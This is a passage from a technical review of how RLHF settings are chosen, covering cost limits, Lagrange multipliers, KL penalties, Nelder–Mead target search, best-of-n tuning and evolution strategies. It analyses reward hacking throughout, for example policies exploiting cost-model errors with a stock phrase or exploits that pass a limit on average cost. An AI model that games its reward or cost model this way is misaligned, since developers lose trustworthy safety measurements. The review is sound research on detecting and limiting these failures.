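Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) reduces this to two models. The method first trains one model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. It then trains the final policy on the harmlessness comparisons, using β times the log-ratio between the first model and the reference policy as the reward. "Primal-dual" means the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier.

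In practice, their main version keeps λ fixed during training. They trained separate models with λ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. An adaptive version starts from the λ = 2 model and trains for only 20 more steps, using an open cost model from Safe RLHF to update λ. The table shows its scores with four limits. Higher scores are better.

| Limit on average cost | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
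| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

A looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, as expected. But moving the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised helpfulness by 5.7 points, about 40% of the range in the table. Either the result is extremely sensitive to the limit or the runs are noisy, and we can't tell which from one figure per limit. The researchers chose 1.495 because it gave a good trade-off, which is how they would have chosen a fixed weight.

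These scores are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The version with λ fixed at 3 scored 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness on the same test set and evaluation models, both much better than the adaptive version at its chosen limit. Yet Du and colleagues report elsewhere that the adaptive version clearly improves on λ = 2. They also found that the final Safe RLHF model beat both of their versions, although it needed far more memory to train.

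### Why the multiplier can overshoot

A multiplier that responds to past violations can keep rising after it has reached the right value. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this with a policy that has two possible answers. The risky answer has a reward of 1 and the safe answer 0, and the policy may give the risky answer at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy. The right multiplier is 1, which cancels the risky answer's extra reward.

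Standard updates do not settle there. The table shows these updates starting from λ = 0, with the policy and λ changing simultaneously. It uses the paper's values of 0.05 for β and 0.6 for both step sizes.

| Update | Risky answer | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.19 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 1.12 |
| 25 | 2% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 34% | 0 |

λ passes 1 at the sixth update, but the policy is still over the limit, so λ keeps climbing. By the time it starts to fall, the policy is abandoning the risky answer almost entirely. After 30 updates, both are nearly back where they started and the cycle begins again.

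A developer who stopped at update 5 would release a very different model from one who stopped at update 20. Standard theory guarantees good results only for an average over the whole run, and Du and colleagues' guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those the run produced. Companies normally release the last model or a chosen checkpoint instead.

Li and colleagues reduce the overshoot with "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate the current trend one step ahead. In their language-model experiments, they replace the current violation in the λ update with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation falls from 2 to 1.5, the update uses 1.0. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the update uses −0.1, so λ starts to fall before the policy meets the limit. In the two-answer example, the optimistic method converges to the right policy.

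Optimistic updates are closely related to PID control, a standard engineering method for keeping a quantity such as temperature at its target. A PID controller responds to the current error (the proportional term), the accumulated error (the integral term) and the error's rate of change (the derivative term). An ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated error, which is why it lags. Optimistic updates sum to the accumulated violation plus the latest violation, apart from a constant, so they add a proportional term. A full PID controller can damp the swings further, but the developer has to choose a strength for each of the three terms.

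The language-model test used large steps to make standard training unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the step size for λ was more than twelve times as large. The optimistic version met the safety limit, and the standard version had worse safety scores. This is good evidence that the optimistic version tolerates badly chosen step sizes, but it does not show an advantage when the steps are sensible. A simpler way to avoid oscillation is to keep the weight constant, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a learned multiplier.

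### Calculating the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed how to calculate λ before training. The formula for the best policy still applies when the reward includes a safety score weighted by λ, so developers can sample responses from the reference model, reweight them for any λ and estimate how safe the best policy would be. They pick the λ that just meets the safety requirement, then train the model once with it. Finding λ means minimising a convex function, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum.

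For the two-answer example, it gives λ = 1 immediately. If the reference policy instead gave the risky answer 60% of the time, reducing this to 30% would need

λ = 1 + β × ln(1.5 / 0.43)

where 1.5 and 0.43 are the old and new odds of the risky answer. This is 1.06 at β = 0.05 and 1.63 at β = 0.5. The right multiplier depends on β, which the developer still has to choose.

The researchers tested the method with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They calculated λ for eight safety margins, which set how much safer the new model had to be than the reference model, and fine-tuned models using those values of λ. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones. Developers can reuse the scored responses for other margins and values of β, so they can see the predicted trade-off before training a model.

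However, the same safety model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so the test could not detect harm that this model misses. The 128,000 samples would also have only about a 12% chance of including a harmful response that the reference model gives once in a million attempts.

### Scaling β with the reward

The KL penalty can also vary from one response to the next. In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find buttons and other elements in screenshots. They reasoned that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimisation, so they multiplied β by each response's reward divided by the maximum possible reward. A response with the maximum reward of 2 gets the full β, one with a reward of 1 gets half, and one with a reward of 0 gets no penalty.

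| β | Scaled by reward? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

Scaling raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points at β = 0.0001, but the last row makes that gain doubtful. A β of one in a million is almost no penalty, so accuracy should be close to the 84.7% at β = 0. Instead it is 7 points lower. If runs vary that much by chance, a 1.8-point gain is weak evidence that scaling helps.

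The rule also has limited value against reward hacking, because a correct answer and an exploit with the same reward get the same coefficient. The developer still has to choose the base value of β, and Kang and colleagues found that their results were highly sensitive to it.

### Setting a cap on the measured KL

A few responses with extreme log-ratios between the two models' probabilities can distort the sampled KL estimate, so some trainers clip each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. A low τ makes the estimate less noisy but less accurate on average.

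Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derived a rule for choosing τ from the amount of evaluation data. It clips this fraction of the responses:

2 × [√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK)]

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of responses per prompt, and δ is the accepted chance that the error bound fails. With 1,000 prompts, four responses each and δ = 0.05, the rule clips the most extreme 14%, and with 10,000 prompts it clips 4.4%. With fewer than 20 prompts, the formula exceeds 100% and τ becomes zero, which removes the KL penalty.

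The rule minimises a bound on the gap between the measured objective and the true one. It does not identify the τ that trains the safest model, and Tang and colleagues present it as a practical heuristic. Clipping also weakens the penalty on the responses that have changed most, which is a drawback for safety. If the reference policy gives an exploit once in a million attempts and the trained policy always gives it, the log-ratio is 13.8. Clipping at τ = 5 reduces this to 5, which cuts the penalty by almost two-thirds.

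### What do developers still have to choose?

None of these methods removes the need to choose settings by hand.

| Method | What the algorithm sets | What the developer still sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 controller | β | Target KL, starting β, speed of adjustment |
| Safe RLHF | λ | Cost limit, starting λ, step size, β |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive version | λ | Cost limit, starting and maximum λ, step size, β |
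| One-shot method | λ | Safety margin, β |
| Reward-scaled β | Penalty on each response | Base β |
| Clipped KL | τ | δ, amount of evaluation data, β |

The new choices can be easier to reason about. In Safe RLHF, a cost of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance that a labeller would mark the response as harmful, which means more to most people than a weight of 1.3. But this helps only if developers choose the limit for its meaning. By the same formula, Du and colleagues' limit of 1.495 corresponds to an 82% chance of a harmful label. They picked it for the scores it produced, so it worked as one more tuning setting.

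A limit on the average also allows some very harmful answers. If 95% of answers have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.3, which meets a limit of −3 even though one answer in 20 is clearly harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model meets its safety limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs rather than only the average.

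Neither change helps if the cost model is wrong. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about 15% of responses as safe or harmful. A policy can exploit such mistakes just as it exploits a reward model. For example, a stock phrase might lower an answer's measured cost to −6. If half the answers use it, the other half can average 0, the boundary of harmfulness, and the policy still meets an average cost limit of −3.

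An adjustable multiplier can make this worse than a fixed weight would. When the measured cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, which weakens the penalty on all harmful answers, including those that the cost model scores correctly. A falling λ may mean that the model has become safer, or that it has learned to produce harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. Telling the two apart requires a measure of harm that is not used in training.

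## Can a simple derivative-free search find safe limits in one run?

An adaptive penalty still needs a target, which the developer has to find. A derivative-free search can look for one during training by trying a limit, measuring the result and using the measurements so far to pick the next limit. In the most direct test, one training run was enough to find limits that worked well. However, the model was small, the scoring was automatic, and the search needed repeated access to a gold reward.

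Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. The first reward, METEOR, measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the real one, allowing for synonyms. The second, the intent reward, is 1 if a classifier gives the reply the same purpose as the real one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

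The gold reward was the average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real reply and three meant to capture variety. The researchers chose them because they would fall when training pushed METEOR or intent too far, and did not try to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether a search finds a peak, but not whether real rewards have peaks that are as easy to find.

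### Where each reward stops being useful

The researchers first trained on one reward at a time, with five seeds and no KL penalty. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. They define a proxy reward's "proxy point" as its level when the gold reward peaks.

With two rewards, the right level for one can depend on the level of the other. Suppose x and y are the two rewards and the gold reward is

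x + y − x² − y² − xy

where the last term appears because both rewards partly encourage the same thing. If y is 0, the best x is 0.5, and the same holds for y if x is 0. But setting both to 0.5 gives a gold reward of 0.25, no better than using one reward alone. The best combination is a third each, which gives 0.33.

Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar effect. They fitted a surface to the measurements from their ten runs, and it peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the proxy points they had found separately. Training towards the joint peak also gave a higher gold reward. But the location of the peak is uncertain, because the surface was a polynomial with 66 coefficients fitted to about 200 measurements, and none of the runs had reached the predicted peak.

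ξ-PPO, a version of PPO, trains towards these targets by keeping the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward at its target. Each reward has its own Lagrange multiplier. If a reward rises above its target, its multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. ξ-PPO reached a higher gold reward than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had chosen those weights from ten tuning runs.

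The targets had to be fairly accurate. Lowering both by 10% made the gold reward rise faster at first but level off lower. Raising both by 10% made training optimise the rewards regardless of the distance from the original model and go past the useful range.

### How Nelder–Mead picks the next limit

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. To avoid needing so many, the researchers put a Nelder–Mead search inside a single run. With two targets, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form a triangle. The policy trains towards one pair, the algorithm measures the gold reward, and training continues towards the next pair.

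In each round, the search tries to replace the worst of the three pairs, first by reflecting it across the midpoint of the other two. If the reflected pair is the best so far, the search expands by trying a point twice as far from the midpoint, and keeps the better of these two new pairs. If the reflected pair is no better than the second-worst, the search contracts by trying a point halfway between the worst pair and the midpoint. If that is no better than the worst pair, the triangle shrinks, with the other two pairs moving halfway towards the best one.

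Suppose the gold reward is 0.70 at the peak and falls off smoothly around it:

0.70 − 10 × [(intent − 0.48)² + (METEOR − 0.23)²]

The table follows the search from a starting triangle some way below the peak.

| Move | Intent target | METEOR target | Gold reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.555 | |
| Start | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.603 | |
| Start | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.611 | |
| Reflect (0.40, 0.14) | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.659 | New best, so expand |
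| Expand | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.687 | Keep |
| Reflect (0.44, 0.14) | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.663 | Keep |
| Reflect (0.40, 0.18) | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.691 | New best, so expand |
| Expand | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.635 | Too far, so keep the reflected pair |
| Reflect (0.42, 0.24) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.683 | Below the second-worst, so contract |
| Contract | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0.688 | Keep |

After the starting triangle and seven more tests, the best pair is within 0.01 of the maximum. The search used neither the formula nor its slope.

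### What one lucky score can do

Now suppose the first pair, (0.40, 0.14), scores 0.620 by luck when its true score is 0.555. The search ranks this worst pair as the best and tries to replace (0.44, 0.14) instead. The reflected pair, (0.36, 0.18), scores 0.531. The contracted pair, (0.42, 0.15), scores 0.600, just below the 0.603 it needs to beat. The triangle therefore shrinks towards (0.40, 0.14), and its two new corners score 0.583 and 0.587, worse than the ones they replaced.

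Even if every later score is exact, the next round fails in the same way and the triangle shrinks again, until it collapses onto the worst of the three starting pairs. Nelder–Mead does not retest its best point, so it cannot detect the mistake.

Some shortcuts in the paper's appendix could add to this problem. If the search proposes a pair within 5% of one the policy has already reached, it reuses the old score without a new test, so a score that was high by chance can be copied to neighbouring pairs. The search also gives the policy at most an eighth of the run to reach each pair. If the policy doesn't get there, the search records the gold reward at the point where it stopped, so the score may belong to quite different reward levels.

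The policy also keeps learning between tests, so a pair's score may depend on which pairs were tested before it. In one example run, the policy passed through a region of high gold reward on its way to the next target, but the search took no measurement there. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest trying Bayesian optimisation instead. Its noise-robust versions would at least treat a lucky score as uncertain.

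### How well did the search work?

The search's single run lasted 256,000 training steps, twice the normal length, and took about 20 hours on one processor. PPO and ξ-PPO each needed about 1.4 million steps, including the ten preliminary runs. The search still reached a higher gold reward than PPO with tuned weights.

Some runs converged to the highest point of the fitted surface and others to a local maximum, which is better than nearby points but not the best overall. The paper gives an example of each but not how often each happened. A developer could not easily tell which one their run had reached, because mapping the surface takes the ten runs that the search is meant to avoid.

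A more important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the policy could reach only a small range of targets, so there was a moderate chance that the starting triangle already contained a fairly good pair. The triangle was also placed close to the untrained model's own scores, because otherwise the search proposed combinations that the policy could not achieve, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Testing random pairs from the same small region would show how much Nelder–Mead itself contributed, but the paper compares it only with PPO and ξ-PPO.

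The search again beat PPO in a test with three rewards and three seeds, this time with a third of the training steps. But the third reward was BLEU, a measure of word overlap that also makes up a sixth of the gold reward. Unless the gold reward was changed for this test, which the paper does not mention, the policy was training directly on part of the score used to judge it.

Measuring the gold reward took little effort here because it was automatic. Searching for a limit that keeps harmful answers rare would take far more. Even telling a 1% failure rate from a 2% one would require more than 18,000 labelled answers for just eight pairs, and Nelder–Mead often has to choose between pairs whose failure rates are much closer than that.

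### Nelder–Mead can fail without noise

Nelder–Mead also has no general guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. In 1998, the mathematician Ken McKinnon published a family of convex functions, each with a single minimum, on which it stops at the wrong point. In one example, the search has to minimise

6x² + y + y² when x ≥ 0, and 360x² + y + y² when x < 0

starting from (0, 0), (1, 1) and approximately (0.843, −0.593). The minimum is at (0, −0.5). In every round, the reflected point lands on the steep side, where x is negative, so the search contracts instead. The corner at (0, 0) never moves, and the triangle gets smaller and flatter until it collapses there, even though slightly lowering y would improve the result.

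This failure depends on a specially chosen starting triangle, so noise and local maxima are probably bigger risks in practice. The usual remedy for all three is to restart from a different triangle and compare the results. Each restart requires more training, which reduces the advantage of a single run.

### The same limits with a learned reward model

METEOR is a fixed formula and the intent reward comes from a simple classifier, so neither is much like the reward models developers use for chat. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried ξ-PPO with a learned reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model Alpaca and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy point where the gold reward peaked in each run and chose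 the most cautious one, instead of searching with Nelder–Mead.

The proxy reward stayed near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied unpredictably. Dai, Chen and colleagues concluded that limiting the proxy reward alone may not be enough to prevent over-optimisation.

A target for the average proxy reward has the same weakness as a limit on average cost, because high-scoring exploits can offset poor answers in the average.

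The result is not a decisive test of ξ-PPO, which the researchers used only as a baseline for their own method. Because their runs had few updates, they also changed how ξ-PPO limits the multiplier, and that change may have affected its stability.

The paper's own method, BSPO, restricts the kind of text the policy writes rather than the reward it receives. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in the responses it is trained on. During reinforcement learning, any token to which it assigns a probability below 0.0001 counts as unfamiliar, and the value function gives that token a very low value. This discourages the policy from writing text that the reward model has not learned to judge.

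Distinguishing answers that contain only familiar tokens from those that don't seems useful. In one run, the proxy and gold reward models agreed on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers contained only familiar tokens and 58.1% otherwise. With BSPO, the gold reward rose throughout training for all three sizes of proxy reward model. In a separate test judged by GPT-4o, the final BSPO model beat the starting model in 61.5% of comparisons, while the final PPO model did so in 46.8%.

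A developer using BSPO still has to choose limits, namely the probability cut-off and the low value. BSPO also cannot correct a reward model that misjudges familiar text. If the training responses contain a lot of flattery and the reward model overrates it, BSPO will treat flattery as safe.

### Searching without retraining

The search is much easier if there is only one setting and changing it requires no training. This is true of best-of-n sampling, where the setting is n, the number of responses to choose from. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm designed to find the best n.

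HedgeTune starts with a sample of responses that have both a proxy and a gold score. It converts each proxy score into a percentile, u, between 0 and 1. The average gold reward for any n is then

∫₀¹ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du

where r(u) is the average gold reward of responses at percentile u. The algorithm looks for the n at which this average stops rising, using a standard numerical method such as bisection.

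Suppose r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. Responses get better as the proxy score rises, except near the very top, where most are exploits. The integral is then n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at n = 10. The average gold reward rises from 0.49 at n = 1 to 0.82 at n = 10, then falls to 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.09 at n = 1,000.

If the gold reward rises with the proxy percentile up to some point and then falls, the average gold reward has at most one turning point, which rules out local optima. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 1%, and 0 for all others. The average is 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, then climbs back to 0.63 at n = 100 and keeps rising. A gold reward that rises and then falls is a reasonable picture of reward hacking, but a developer should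 plot the whole curve of the average against n before assuming it has only one turning point.

The researchers tested their approach with small proxy reward models on 800 prompts, each with 12,600 responses. Where over-optimisation occurred, they found a value of n that avoided it. The test needed about ten million gold scores, which only an automatic judge could supply. The researchers suggest calibrating once with an AI judge or a reward model that is too expensive for routine use.

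They also tuned a softer version of best-of-n, which samples a response with probability proportional to exp(score/β). In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, this raised the gold reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that softer selection is most useful when the proxy reward is poor.

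HedgeTune could also help developers choose β for training. Khalaf and colleagues show that drawing n at random from a Poisson distribution and adding 1 gives almost the same distribution of responses as the best policy given by the formula. When the rewards are percentiles, the two KL divergences differ by less than 0.01 nats for the same average proxy reward. A developer could therefore sample from the original model to preview how the gold reward would change with β, although training may produce a different policy.

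### Training the weights without gradients

Evolution strategies apply derivative-free search to the model's weights instead of its settings. At each step, the algorithm makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights and measures each copy's reward. It then updates the original weights:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised reward × noise)

Here α is the learning rate. If four copies earn rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2, their standardised rewards are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The weights move towards the noise in the first two copies and away from the noise in the last two. The method only has to run the model, not calculate how each weight affected the reward.

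In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters in this way. *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about their paper, says 30 copies per step were enough. It also says the method gave consistent results across seeds, needed no grid search over settings and hacked its reward less than reinforcement learning did.

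The claim about reward hacking is based on one task that rewarded models only for short answers. Reinforcement learning often produced very short text that did not answer the question. Evolution strategies did this far less often and stayed closer to the original model, measured by KL divergence. This is encouraging, but the task was simple and had an obvious exploit.

Several commenters on the post doubted that the result would generalise. With very little noise, evolution strategies estimate the same gradient as ordinary reinforcement learning, so they should find the same exploits. With more noise, they maximise the average reward over nearby weights, which favours behaviour that survives small changes to the model. Gradient regularisation rests on similar reasoning, and neither method protects against broad, flat errors in the reward.

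Later work has not settled the question. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO, but, as its title suggests, it focuses on accuracy and the geometry of the trained models. A better test would use both methods to train models on tasks with known flaws, then compare the number of exploits at the same level of task performance. It would also include GRPO with a tuned KL penalty.

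The developer still has to choose the learning rate, the amount of noise and the number of copies, and settings that worked on a few tasks may not work on others.

Evolution strategies do give developers one new option, which is to use the result of an entire safety evaluation as the reward. This is possible because the algorithm needs only one score for each copy of the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses evolution strategies because its reward depends on two separate outputs, a model's answer to a question and its answer about whether it knows the answer. But a safety evaluation used as the reward would become a proxy reward, with the usual risk of over-optimisation.

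## Do default settings carry over to a new model or task?

Default settings often produce a usable first run, but they do not carry over reliably. The same β can produce a much stronger penalty in one codebase than in another, and a value that works with one reward model can fail with another. The published tests discussed here measure reward, accuracy or an AI judge's preference, and none measures harmful behaviour.

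### Why the same β can be a different penalty

A given β has less effect when the rewards are larger, and their scale can vary even within one project. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, trained reward models of three sizes on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion one and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion one. The researchers used β = 0.05 with all three, so the penalty was about 40% stronger, relative to the spread of scores, for the middle size than for the largest.

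They also shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Adding a constant to every score leaves the best policy unchanged, so the shift did not correct the difference in spread, but it does affect other settings in reward units. For example, their recipe gives a fixed score of −1 to any summary that does not end properly. In one published example, the largest reward model gave −3.4 to a complete summary from a fine-tuned model, so on that scale an unfinished summary would have scored better. The trained models did learn to finish their summaries, but a constant like this needs checking whenever the reward model changes.

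GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, σ, which changes the scale again. If the KL penalty is in the loss, it isn't divided by σ, so the effective coefficient is β × σ and varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, with rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.04. If half the attempts succeed, σ is 0.5 and the effective coefficient is 0.02. If only one succeeds, σ is 0.24 and the coefficient is about 0.01. The penalty is therefore about half as strong when only one attempt is rewarded, and that attempt may be exploiting the checker.

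Putting the penalty in the reward avoids this, because normalisation then scales the reward and the penalty together. However, PPO's clipping can then cancel the penalty along with the rest of a token's update, whereas a separate penalty in the loss would still apply. A penalty in the reward can also count against an early token that causes drift later in the response.

The largest discrepancies can come from whether the code sums or averages the KL divergence over tokens. Suppose a 50-token summary has a total divergence of 10 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.5 if the code sums over tokens but 0.01 if it averages. For a 10,000-token response, averaging would weaken the penalty 10,000-fold. The balance between reward and penalty doesn't change if the code averages the reward term in the same way, as some GRPO implementations do.

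Even dropout, a common training option that randomly switches off parts of the network, can distort the measured KL divergence. With dropout on, the same model gives the same text different probabilities each time, so the measurement includes drift that didn't come from training. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off for this reason.

### How the KL estimator changes the penalty

Trainers estimate KL divergence from sampled responses, usually with one of three formulas:

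k1 = ln(π/π_ref)

k2 = ½ × [ln(π/π_ref)]²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + ln(π/π_ref)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the sampled response or token. Suppose training raises the share of responses that use an exploit from 1% to 50%. The true divergence is then 1.61 nats.

| Estimator | Value for the exploit | Value for any other response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
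| k1 | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| k2 | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| k3 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

k1 and k3 are both correct on average, while k2 is accurate only for small changes. k3 is also never negative and varies less between samples in this example, which makes it attractive for monitoring.

An estimator that measures drift correctly can still push the policy in the wrong direction. When the penalty is in the loss, the software usually calculates how the estimate changes for the responses already sampled. This calculation leaves out how new weights would change which responses the policy produces.

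| Estimator | Average effect in the reward | Average effect in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct KL penalty | No penalty |
| k2 | Not a KL penalty | Correct KL penalty |
| k3 | Not a KL penalty | Penalty on the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π) |

These results assume that the responses come from the current policy. With k1 in the loss, the penalty pushes down the probability of every sampled response equally. Because probabilities sum to 1, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise. With k2, the push on each response is proportional to ln(π/π_ref), as the true KL penalty requires. With k3, it is proportional to 1 − π_ref/π, which never exceeds 1, however much more likely the response has become than under the reference model.

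This matters because DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO puts k3 in the loss. The reversed divergence mostly penalises a policy for making its old responses less likely, and does little to discourage new ones. If a policy starts producing an exploit half the time and otherwise responds as before, the reversed divergence is only about 0.69 nats, however rare the exploit used to be, whereas the ordinary KL divergence is higher the rarer the exploit was, with no upper limit.

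In the first section's three-answer example, the exploit's share at β = 1 is 8% with the ordinary penalty. If each answer is a single token and training reaches the optimum, using k3 in the loss raises this to 56%. At β = 0.25, the share is instead higher under the ordinary penalty (98%) than under k3 (89%), because the reversed divergence heavily penalises dropping the usual answers altogether. So no single conversion factor can translate β between the two penalties.

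### Converting β between two codebases

Conversion is easier when only the reward scale differs. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, used Huang and colleagues' recipe and the same β of 0.05. Both codebases put k1 in the reward and sum it over tokens. But Çağatan and Akgün also divide the reward by its running standard deviation, σ, so their training maximises

score/σ − β × KL

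Multiplying this by σ gives score − (σ × β) × KL, which has the same best policy. A β in their code is therefore equivalent to σ × β in Huang and colleagues' code. The table converts in both directions, assuming the two projects' reward models had the same spread of scores.

| Model size | σ | β in Çağatan and Akgün's code that matches 0.05 in Huang's | β in Huang's code that matches 0.05 in Çağatan and Akgün's |
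|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 0.026 | 0.096 |

The same published value was therefore probably 1.4 to 1.9 times as strong in the later experiments. This conversion is approximate because the running standard deviation, σ, changes during training. If the policy's responses start to receive more similar scores, σ falls and the effective penalty weakens.

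When the estimators differ too, it is more practical to try several values of β in the new codebase and pick the one that gives a similar KL divergence after a short run, although the two models may still behave differently.

### One recipe for three model sizes

Huang and colleagues' results are some of the best evidence in favour of defaults. They were reproducing an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, which had tuned the learning rate separately for each stage of training. They used one learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, at all three model sizes. They trained every model with four seeds and published the failures.

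Larger models did better, as in the original work. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of the output ran whole sentences together without spaces. At β = 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but the reward model's scores were high enough that the total reward still exceeded that of the healthy runs. A developer who compared only total reward would have picked a failed run, although the high KL divergence was a warning sign.

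The reward model was probably a large part of the problem. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. A penalty that was strong enough for a better reward model was too weak for this one.

Four good runs are also only limited evidence that a setting is reliable on the larger models, because a setting that fails a third of the time would still succeed on all four seeds about 20% of the time.

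Huang and colleagues reused β = 0.05 for DPO to match PPO. The DPO model's implied reward picked the better summary less often than an ordinary reward model did, at all three sizes and with all four seeds. They list β as one possible cause but did not test other values.

### How wide is the range that works?

A default is more likely to carry over if a wide range of nearby values works equally well. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that played Crafter, a survival game, through text. The model could write a plan before any move or keep following its current one. The researchers trained it with PPO, using five values of β.

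| β | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Planned only once, at the start of each game |
| 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 | Similar progress, with 0.1 slightly best |
| 0.3 | Learned too little and kept attempting invalid moves |

The values of β that worked spanned a factor of two, which is reassuring for a developer who keeps the same code and reward. Halving β from its best value caused one failure, though, and tripling it caused another. The conversion for the 6.9-billion-parameter model above changes β by a factor of 1.9, so copying 0.1 into another codebase could cause the first failure.

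The safe range also depends on other settings. Paglieri and colleagues list β = 0.05 for their reinforcement-learning runs, but the same value failed in this test, where they deliberately left out learning-rate warm-up (gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training) to make the test harder. A β that works with warm-up may therefore fail without it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a wider flat region. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three rounds with a DPO-based method, collecting new preferences in each. The table shows the results after the third round.

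| β | Grade-school mathematics | Win rate on general prompts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77.8% | 92.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 78.4% | 92.8% | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 77.3% | 92.3% | 0.59 |

A tenfold change in β made little difference, but the researchers also adjusted the weight on a bonus for exploring unfamiliar responses to keep its product with β constant. The result therefore does not show that β alone can change tenfold with little effect. The same preference model supplied the training labels and determined the win rate, so the test could miss over-optimisation against that model.

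### Does the tolerable drift depend on model size?

Çağatan and Akgün compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses and needs no reference policy. They trained Pythia models of the same three sizes as Huang and colleagues, with one seed per setting. They used RLOO instead of PPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

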